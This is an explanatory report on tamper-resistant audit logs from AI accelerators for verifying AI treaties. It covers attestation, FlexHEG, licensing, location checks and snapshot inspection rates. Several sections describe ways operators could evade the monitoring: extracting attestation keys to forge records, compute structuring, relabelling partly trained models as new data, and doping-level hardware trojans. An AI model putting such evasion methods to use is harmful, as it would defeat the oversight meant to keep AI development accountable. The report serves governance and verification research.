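# Tamper-resistant audit logs from AI chips: how computation is recorded and attested, and what the records can leak

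## What a compute log is for, and the cryptography it uses

A compute log is a record of the computations a data centre runs, which the operator cannot change afterwards without being detected. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have proposed such logs to check whether companies and states follow agreed rules. The entries would come from accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs) or from devices attached to them, and each entry would carry a cryptographic signature. Nobody has deployed a complete system. Engineers have built and measured some of the parts, and the rest exist as designs.

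Suppose two rival states agree that certain large data centres on their territory will run only AI models that both have approved. Each wants to know that the other is complying, but neither will let the other look inside, because the machines hold training data, customers' conversations, perhaps military work, and above all model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

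One answer is to send inspectors anyway. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware by hand could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That may well be right where a state admits them, but the precedent from nuclear arms control is discouraging. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, partly because every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

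A log is meant to provide some of the assurance of a visit without the visit itself. The operator hands over fingerprints of its work as the work happens. An outsider can learn almost nothing from these, but they commit the operator to one account of that work, and the outsider can later demand that a few be checked under controlled conditions.

### The claims a log could support

The coarsest claim is about total training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. This number is a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, the model may be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how "compute accounting" could test the claim. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then argues that the unexplained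 chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

An imaginary fleet of 200,000 accelerators has 144 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 98% of them, 2.88 million remain unconfirmed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, those hours are enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the unconfirmed total passes the limit by the end of the third month, so a patient cheater could exceed it using only unconfirmed hours.

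A different claim is that a site does no undeclared training, only inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. A state might promise to pause training while its companies go on serving customers. Another claim may be that the site serves only listed models, as in the opening case. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification devices, gives both claims as examples, along with the claim that a training run follows agreed code and data.

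Total operation counts are of little use for checking whether only approved models were run, since an approved and an unapproved model can use the same number of operations. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya therefore asks for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden task, and that a system able to detect this would also detect cruder violations.

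A compute log doesn't cover a secret data centre, because the chips there produce no entries. Scher and Thiergart would deal with this by tracking chips from the factory onwards.

### Provers, verifiers and covert adversaries

The prover is the party whose computing is being checked, usually the operator of the data centre. The verifier is the party that does the checking, which may be a regulator, an inspectorate or a rival state. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that under a treaty each state may have to be both at once. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies, and the verifier is another government doing the same, which would like to use the inspection system to steal weights, code and data.

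Perfect security against opponents like these is probably out of reach. The case for a log rests on a weaker requirement, which Aumann and Lindell set out in 2007 in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly planned for "semi-honest" opponents, who follow the rules but snoop, and "malicious" ones, who will do anything. Defences against malicious opponents were often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell described a type in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule, but only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy fairly well.

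Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. A protocol meets the definition if honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, so some cheating may still succeed. In their example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a circuit and the other opens one at random to check that it is sound, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10.

Cankaya carries the idea over to treaties as a simple inequality. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

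*p* × *C* > *G*.

Random sampling can make *p* large at little expense. Let each accelerator in the example fleet produce one signed record a minute, or 288 million records a day in all. An operator who secretly diverts 1,000 accelerators for a day must falsify 1.44 million of them. A verifier who checks just 288 records a day, one in a million, will hit at least one false record with probability

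1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,440,000 ≈ 0.76.

If the operator keeps it up for a week, the figure passes 99.99%.

The calculation assumes that a check on a false record always exposes it and that an honest record never fails. Aumann and Lindell could write the second condition into their definition because their protocols accuse only parties that cheated. But in hardware, a mismatch may come from fraud, a stray particle that flips a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya warns that a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The inequality could also fail if a secret lead in AI brought a lasting, decisive advantage, since *G* might then exceed any penalty the other side could impose. Daley allows for this possibility and adds that the leading state would then have little reason to accept monitoring.

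### Four cryptographic tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, typically 256 bits long whatever the length of the original. Changing one comma in a thousand-page treaty produces a completely different hash. In practice, nobody can recover the text from its hash or produce a second text with the same hash.

A commitment lets someone fix data now without showing it and reveal it later. For example, a forecaster could publish the hash of an election prediction in June and the prediction in December, and readers could check that the two match. But if there are only two candidates, anyone could hash both names in June and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the forecaster hashes the name together with a salt, a string of random bits, and reveals both in December.

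A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. If a chip signs the statement "model 7 ran from 14:02 to 14:03", anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, because a chip with doctored software can produce a valid signature on a false statement. Engineers call it attestation when a device signs a statement about its identity, its software or the work it did.

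A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. For instance, an operator could prove that the figures hidden in a month of commitments add up to less than the agreed limit, without disclosing any of them. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a "plan B" for AI workloads, to adopt if they mature, even though they seem to suit the two states' needs.

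### Airgapped data centres

Many of these proposals assume an airgapped data centre, which has no network connection to the outside except links that are expressly permitted. Developers have their own reason to isolate sites that hold model weights, since a thief who copies the weight file gets the result of an enormously expensive training run for free. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has urged US agencies to settle on guidelines for preventing weight theft and to test them in a government facility.

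Isolating a data centre also helps the verifier. Monitoring a model's use requires knowing where all its copies are, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that an operator gains little from secretly training a model if the results cannot leave the building undetected.

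But a log's signed records must flow continuously from the isolated site to a rival state, which creates two dangers. The records may reveal more than the agreement intended, including trade secrets and private data. Secrets may also be smuggled out of the site inside messages that look entirely valid.

### How the idea developed

The idea of compute logs grew out of a broader complaint that outsiders could not test what AI developers said about themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence. Its recommendations included audit trails for safety-critical systems, security features in AI accelerators, and detailed measurement of the computing power that a single project uses. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combined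 these ideas in a scheme where chips log training by saving occasional snapshots of the weights, and inspectors use the snapshots to check whether large training runs comply with rules.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, moved from recording computation to enforcing rules on it. A second processor, sealed in with the accelerator, would check each job against rules such as a limit on total FLOP or a requirement to hold a valid licence, and tampering would permanently disable the device. Part of the appeal was diplomatic, because checks on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries or human inspections. The hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

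The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed hard-to-falsify audit trails and hardware attestation among the ways to verify developers' conduct. In technical reports from the same period, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the mechanisms they surveyed still needed years of research.

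Much of the work in 2026 favours devices that engineers can fit to existing hardware, because new accelerators take years to design and manufacture. Cankaya also doubts that rival states could ever be sure a complex chip had not been sabotaged. The working paper therefore calls for equipment that an operator could install within weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1%. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, and the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes its findings, including failures. Both are rack-scale trials, several orders of magnitude smaller than the sites a treaty would cover.

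In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

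### The path of one record

The designs differ in where the recorder sits and who must be trusted, but most can be described with the same sequence of steps. The sequence here follows Cankaya's trace from step 5 onwards.

1. An accelerator does some work, say a minute of answering users' questions with an approved model.
2. A device captures evidence of the work. It may be the accelerator itself, a second chip beside it, or a network tap, which copies the traffic on a data link without interrupting it.
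3. The device hashes the evidence and signs the result. This is the record. At 200 bytes each, the records of the example fleet come to 57.6 gigabytes a day. The prover keeps the underlying data.
4. The record enters a log that commits the prover to the whole sequence, so that a later deletion or insertion will show.
5. A commitment leaves the data centre over a permitted link. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, and the prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that nothing else went with them.
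6. Some time later the verifier picks commitments at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them. The data go into a closed computing environment inside the prover's own facility.
7. Machines there compare the data with the hashes, run the computation again and test it against the rules. Each side relies on its own machines, and a verdict leaves only if they agree.

If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, investigators have to find out whether the prover misdescribed the job or something broke. If the two sides' machines disagree, no verdict is released, and investigators have to find out why. If none of these problems occurs, the verifier receives only the hashes it asked about.

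## How a chip signs statements about its own work

A valid signature on a record proves only which key signed it. To believe the record, the verifier also needs to know what software wrote it and who could have used the key. Chipmakers already offer evidence on both points through remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as finding out whether the other end of a connection is in "an intended operating state".

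### Remote attestation step by step

At the factory, the chipmaker gives each chip its own private key, which is never supposed to leave the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia, for example, writes a key into fuses on every H100 accelerator. Anyone can use the certificate to confirm that a signature came from a genuine H100 and to identify which one.

When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program hashes the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, before starting it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software cannot overwrite them, so doctored firmware can't remove the evidence that it loaded.

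The verifier then sends a new random number, called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements in a report and signs it. Without the nonce, an operator could save an accurate report on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, after loading different firmware.

Last, the verifier checks the signature, confirms that the chipmaker has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values, the published hashes of approved firmware. An airgapped site can run these checks too. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia supports attestation against a local table of public keys, without contacting the company's servers. For a treaty, they suggest that each state monitoring the manufacture of the devices publish its own table, so that third parties can compare the tables.

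A chip's signed statements depend on its root of trust, the circuit that holds the key and takes the first measurement. Most chipmakers keep the design of this circuit secret. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design that any chipmaker can build into its products. At each stage of start-up, Caliptra derives a signing key from the new firmware measurement and a secret unique to the chip. Altered firmware gives a different measurement and therefore a different key, so it cannot sign as the approved version would. Anyone can study the design, but that doesn't prove that a factory followed it.

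### Loaded software and completed work

Suppose all 200,000 accelerators in the example fleet pass attestation at nine in the morning. The verifier then knows that the chips are genuine and started with approved firmware, but not what they did at ten. An accelerator's work arrives after start-up, when the host computer sends it model weights, data and small programs called kernels. The same approved firmware will run either a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training job. The start-up measurement also doesn't change if an attacker exploits a bug in the firmware once it is running.

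MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* treats attestation at launch as well established but calls continuous attestation at runtime "largely undefined".

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can narrow the gap. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. Petrie and Aarne describe a version from the company EQTY Lab. Hardware keys in the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, together with a new session key. The session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the listed software ran on the listed data in a particular environment.

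The verifier still has to trust the logging software, because the hardware attests only that this software was loaded, and the software reports everything after that. Petrie and Aarne point out that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from running other software without logging.

In 2026, the closest thing to a standard for such records is TRACE, an open format for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The security company OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the research institute TII, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which took over its governance in August. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, for a payments agent, identifies the model by a hash of its weights. It also includes the TEE's measurement, a hash of the policy in force and a hash covering the agent's three tool calls. A public registry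 that accepts additions but no deletions holds an anchor for each record.

That goes well beyond a statement about start-up. But TRACE describes what an agent did and under which policy, while a treaty verifier would mostly want to know what the chips computed. The sample contains no count of operations, and nothing in it would reveal a second job on the same hardware. TRACE's developers released the format in June as a preview and warned that they might still make breaking changes.

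### Stolen attestation keys

TRACE and similar schemes assume that the attestation key stays inside the chip. Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 recovered attestation keys from commercial trusted execution environments. An operator with such a key could sign a made-up record on an ordinary computer, and the signature would pass every check.

Vendors designed commercial TEEs largely to keep a cloud customer's data private from the cloud company's software and staff. This makes them a poor fit for compute logs, where the potential attacker is the operator, who owns the machines, can buy spares to practise on and can take years to develop an attack. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing, its TEE system for GPUs, would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They judged TEE-backed records probably insecure against a sophisticated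 actor with unrestricted physical access. They thought the records might be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them.

The damage from one stolen key depends on which signatures the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a signature from any genuine chip, the operator could use one stolen key to sign invented records for the whole fleet. If the verifier keeps a registry that ties each key to one installed chip, the operator must break into every chip it wants to lie about. Diverting 1,000 accelerators would then require 1,000 keys, with some risk of discovery each time. Even with a registry, a verifier that learns of a stolen key can revoke it but must also doubt every record the key has signed since the theft, and it may not know when the theft happened.

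### FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure

In FlexHEG, a second processor sealed in with the accelerator signs the reports, instead of the accelerator itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls it the guarantee processor. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it signs a claim about whether they meet the agreed rules. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both chips and all the accelerator's memory. The data stay inside, so a verifier could learn that training a model took less than some amount of FLOP without learning the exact figure.

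The arrangement helps because the guarantee processor can be small, simple and open to inspection, even though the accelerator remains a proprietary chip that nobody outside the manufacturer fully understands. Petrie and Aarne would ideally make the guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then recompute random samples of the accelerator's results with roughly half a percent of the accelerator's capacity.

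Their preferred layout puts a component they call an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, because a sensor off to one side would be easier to feed false readings. The interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, which takes more computing power the closer the interlock sits to the accelerator's core. They estimate that on an H100, encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from the chip's memory would take about 11%.

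A manufacturer could build the guarantee processor into new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne expect that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. A quicker route is to replace the network card, which connects accelerators to the wider cluster, with a version that does the monitoring. When they wrote, there was only a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use.

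The enclosure has to protect the signing key and the readings. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which is enough against a covert adversary if inspectors can examine the devices. A tamper-responsive one acts during the attack. For example, designers can run a conducting mesh through the walls and monitor its electrical properties. If a cut changes those properties, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. For rules that must hold even against an operator who doesn't mind being caught, the device could also destroy the accelerator, for instance with a voltage surge from a bank of capacitors.

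Another option is to derive the key from physical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the key is lost without needing a battery. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine this method with active sensors.

Engineers have protected small cryptographic devices this way for decades, but an AI accelerator is much harder to seal. A single chip may give off 1,200 watts of heat, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. Accelerators also fail fairly often, and nobody can repair one without breaking the seal. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but a single break-in then exposes many chips. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

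### Combining claims across devices

A large training run may use 100,000 accelerators, and each one in isolation appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. A useful claim about the run therefore has to combine evidence from all of them. The obvious method is for every device to log every kernel. At the 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator that Petrie and Aarne estimate, the example fleet would generate 2 gigabytes a second. For a claim about total FLOP, they propose a much smaller running tally:

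1. At start-up, each device clears its memory, creates a new session ID and sets its own FLOP count to zero.
2. Whenever it sends data to another device, it attaches a table of every session ID it knows and the count for each.
3. The receiving device adds any IDs it lacks. Where both tables have a count for the same ID, it keeps the higher one.
4. When a result leaves the cluster, the device signs a certificate based on the table. The sum of the counts covers all the work that could have contributed to the result.

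The separate rows prevent double counting. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate rows, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A row needs about 28 bytes, so the table for the example fleet would be 5.6 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

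A developer could try to cheat by exporting a half-trained model and later importing it as "new data" with a FLOP count of zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose that the device hash all incoming data, and that the developer provide either an auditor's explanation of the data or proof that it is several months old. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

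### Licences as log entries

Offline licensing requires a signed statement before the work starts, whereas the records described so far are made during or after it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, a short file signed by a regulator or other issuer. A meter on the chip counts use, and when the licence's allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. Clock cycles are a good candidate for the meter because they are easy to count and roughly track the number of operations in a training run.

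Each licence works only on the chip it names. It also carries a number that rises by one with each new licence, and the chip rejects old numbers, so the operator can't use a licence twice. To detect forgeries, the chip checks the signature with a public key held in memory that nobody can modify. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, though for commercial reasons.

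Under this system, the issuer can build a log with almost no extra effort by keeping a copy of each licence it issues. If the example fleet needed weekly licences, the log would gain 200,000 entries a week. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one accelerator's weekly allowance is about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the whole fleet's is about 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total is an upper limit on the fleet's work, and the operator can't delete entries that the regulator wrote. Because licences are sent into the data centre, little information has to leave it except renewal requests.

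The ceiling is loose, however. At full speed the fleet would pass a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half, and the licences would not show whether it had spent that time training or answering users. An authorisation is more informative if it covers a particular job, and FlexHEG has an optional feature of this kind. Before a group of accelerators can exchange data, each guarantee processor must send an outside authority a list of the devices it would connect to and receive a signed approval, which may limit bandwidth or time. A chronological record of these approvals would show which chips could work together and when.

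Licensing can also compel operators to hand over the rest of the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that licence renewal could depend on auditors having received evidence about earlier use, so an operator who withheld records would soon have no working chips.

All this assumes an accurate meter and a throttle that the operator can't bypass. If either fails, the chip does unlicensed work and the log looks normal. Licensing also lets whoever issues the licences shut down somebody else's data centre. O'Gara and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of several parties issuing licences together.

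### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The signed statement closest to becoming a legal requirement is a simpler one about a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. Like other attestation, location checks are vulnerable to key extraction, since an owner with the key could answer from a permitted country while the chip ran elsewhere. Airgapped sites also cannot answer challenges over the internet, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem.

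Members of Congress introduced the US Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that audits at predictable times would let a smuggler move the evidence beforehand.

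By 9 December 2026 the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The committee's version concerns the diversion of chips, so a chip could satisfy it without recording what it computed.

Chipmakers have objected on two grounds, feasibility and security. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that Nvidia could meet the mandates. If he is right, the feasibility objection is weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,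 Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches in chips would give hackers and hostile states a way in. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar argument about location checks in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, and expects them to weaken the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that checks based on timed signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance.

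The reply seems mostly right for a location check alone, because the chip signs a random number and the server gains no control over the chip, though any new code may contain bugs. Reber's objection applies more strongly to licensing, because an outsider who stole or misused the issuing key could interfere with a whole fleet of chips.

FlexHEG's designers propose to limit this danger by publishing the guarantee processor's design, requiring an agreed number of parties to sign each firmware update, and keeping the tamper response on a separate circuit that nobody can trigger remotely. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the guarantee processor could block an accelerator that misses a required update, with updates due perhaps every three months. Parties with enough votes to withhold an update could then stop the chips without any backdoor.

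### The dispute over a mutually trusted chip

Under a treaty, FlexHEG would require both sides to trust the same guarantee processor. Cankaya thinks this is the wrong goal and urges researchers to give it much lower priority. One reason is the hardware trojan, which is sabotage hidden in a circuit. Researchers have demonstrated trojans that a factory could insert by changing only the doping, the chemical treatment that gives parts of the silicon their electrical properties. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

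The other reason is that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that rival states could both trust and, by Cankaya's account, have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each state relies on its own machines, so the two sides need to agree only about parts with no computing logic, such as passive optical splitters, which both can take apart and inspect.

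Petrie and Aarne suggest several defenses against sabotage of the guarantee processor. Inspectors could pick finished processors at random and scan them against the published design. The checking logic could run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Their uniform structure is easier to inspect, and engineers can vary the configuration so that a saboteur can't predict which parts will matter. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, although Petrie and Aarne admit that a single compromised processor might then more easily disrupt the accelerator.

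Scanning does little against the doping attack, because the altered chip's layout would match the original. The majority vote looks stronger, since a saboteur would have to corrupt two suppliers to forge a claim, and the suppliers could be in rival countries. But the vote doesn't protect the enclosure or its sensors, and Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably get past those.

The dispute matters less within one country, because a regulator and a company may be willing to trust the same manufacturer. For a treaty between the United States and China in the next few years, Cankaya has the better case. Neither side has a guarantee processor that the other would accept, and devices outside the accelerator don't require them to agree on one. But these devices can only help expose a forbidden job later, whereas the guarantee processor proposed in FlexHEG could stop it from running.

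## What each record contains

Designers must decide how much detail each record contains. Coarse fields require little storage and disclose little, but they support only rough claims about the computation. Finer fields can identify the model and even the text it processed, and they require the prover to store far more data for later checks. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels: compute accounting, which measures how much work a chip did; workload classification, which identifies the type of work, such as training or inference; and detailed verification of the specific model and data.

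### Identity, time and licence

Every record needs a device ID, so that the verifier can match it to a registered chip, and a counter that rises by one with each record, so that a missing record leaves a gap. The counter has to keep its value when the chip loses power. Otherwise the operator could switch the chip off, let the counter start again and reuse the old numbers.

Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the counter in ordinary memory and copying its value to flash perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for a last copy if the power fails. A chip without a capacitor could round its counter up each time it starts. This would leave harmless gaps in the numbering, which the verifier would have to distinguish from deleted records.

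The time in each record shows which chips were working at once, which a verifier needs to know to distinguish one large job from many small ones. But the operator controls the clock's surroundings and may be able to slow it by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. Comparing the recorded times with the arrival times of the commitments helps detect this, because a slow clock falls steadily behind.

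If chips need a licence to run, a record can also include the licence number. The issuer can then add up the operations recorded under a licence and compare the total with the number the licence allows.

### Operations and class of workload

AI chips already have performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Engineers built these counters for debugging, so the user can reset them. Meters for compute accounting must prevent this. Accounting may also need several kinds of meter, since a count of arithmetic operations alone doesn't distinguish training from inference. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests a job spread over many of them.

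A class field would record the kind of work. The prover could declare it, or software could infer it from measurements. O'Gara and colleagues list some signs of large-scale training: many accelerators, steady use close to peak capacity, and the communication patterns that appear when chips share one job. A prover could blur these signs with irrelevant computation or split the job across several data centres. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call such evasion "compute structuring" and work out how a cloud provider could detect it, though under a treaty the provider may be on the prover's side.

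Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work from outside signs such as power use would be difficult against a state. They think temporary access to the code would improve the odds by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples. They find limiting the wiring more promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and only a slow link to everything else, fast enough for the text of users' conversations but too slow for the gradients, the weight adjustments that chips in a large training run must constantly exchange. Inspectors who had confirmed the wiring could then rely on the inference label without looking at any code.

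### Weight hashes and Shavit's snapshots

A hash of the weights in a chip's memory identifies the model exactly. If an operator secretly trained an approved model a little further, the new hash wouldn't match any on the approved list. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip hashes only its own part, called a shard, and the list needs a hash for every shard. A matching hash doesn't prove that the chip used those weights, because a second model could be running from another part of memory.

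During training the weights change at every step, so no list can include them in advance. The scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* requires the developer to explain afterwards where the weights came from:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its weight shard to the operator's own storage. If the operator could predict the moment, it could swap in fake weights just before.
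2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript. This consists of the data in the order used, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and random seed), and complete copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
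4. The verifier picks chips at random from a registry of owners. An inspector visits them, or the operator ships them to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to those weights. An airgapped cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the training and compares the result with the logged shard.
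6. If the transcript holds up, the cluster checks it against the agreed rules, which might cover total compute, types of data or scores on dangerous tasks.

A shard contains millions or billions of values, and nearly everything that happened earlier in the run affects them. Shavit considers it plausible, but has not proved, that a developer could not find a second legitimate history leading to the same shard. A developer could more easily lie by declaring that the logged weights were the random starting point, or by reporting one long run as many short ones. To block both lies, Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known generator, and to log a hash of the data and settings before training begins.

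### How often a chip must log

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* bases its calculation on a training run of *H* FLOP that lasts *T* days. If each chip performs *a* FLOP a day, the run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If the owner has *C* chips in all, a randomly chosen one belongs to the run with probability *H*/(*aTC*).

The chip must also have logged something. Snapshots come at random, on average *f* times a day. If the verifier inspects every *T*ₘ days, the chance that a chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot by then is 1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ). One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability

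*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f T*ₘ)).

After *n* inspections, the chance of having found nothing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier needs

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

inspections, spread evenly over the length of the run.

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP uses Nvidia H100s that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so completing it in a year takes 314 chips. The owner has 100,000 chips, and the verifier inspects every 30 days and wants a 90% chance of detecting the run. With a snapshot every ten days on average, the formula gives 771 chip inspections a year. The other rows below apply the formula to different logging rates.

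| Average time between snapshots | Chips in the run with a snapshot after 30 days | Inspections needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost 100% | 733 |
| 10 days | 95% | 771 |
| 30 days | 63% | 1,160 |
| 100 days | 26% | 2,829 |

One snapshot every ten days is often enough. Daily snapshots would save the verifier only 38 inspections a year, and each extra snapshot interrupts the chip and possibly every other chip waiting for it. With one snapshot every ten days and an *H* of 10²⁵, the example fleet requires 611 inspections a year, about 50 a month.

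Strictly speaking, these figures apply to catching a run of 2*H* operations. A snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. A verifier who wants to catch runs as they reach 10²⁵ FLOP must use half that number as *H* in the formula, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

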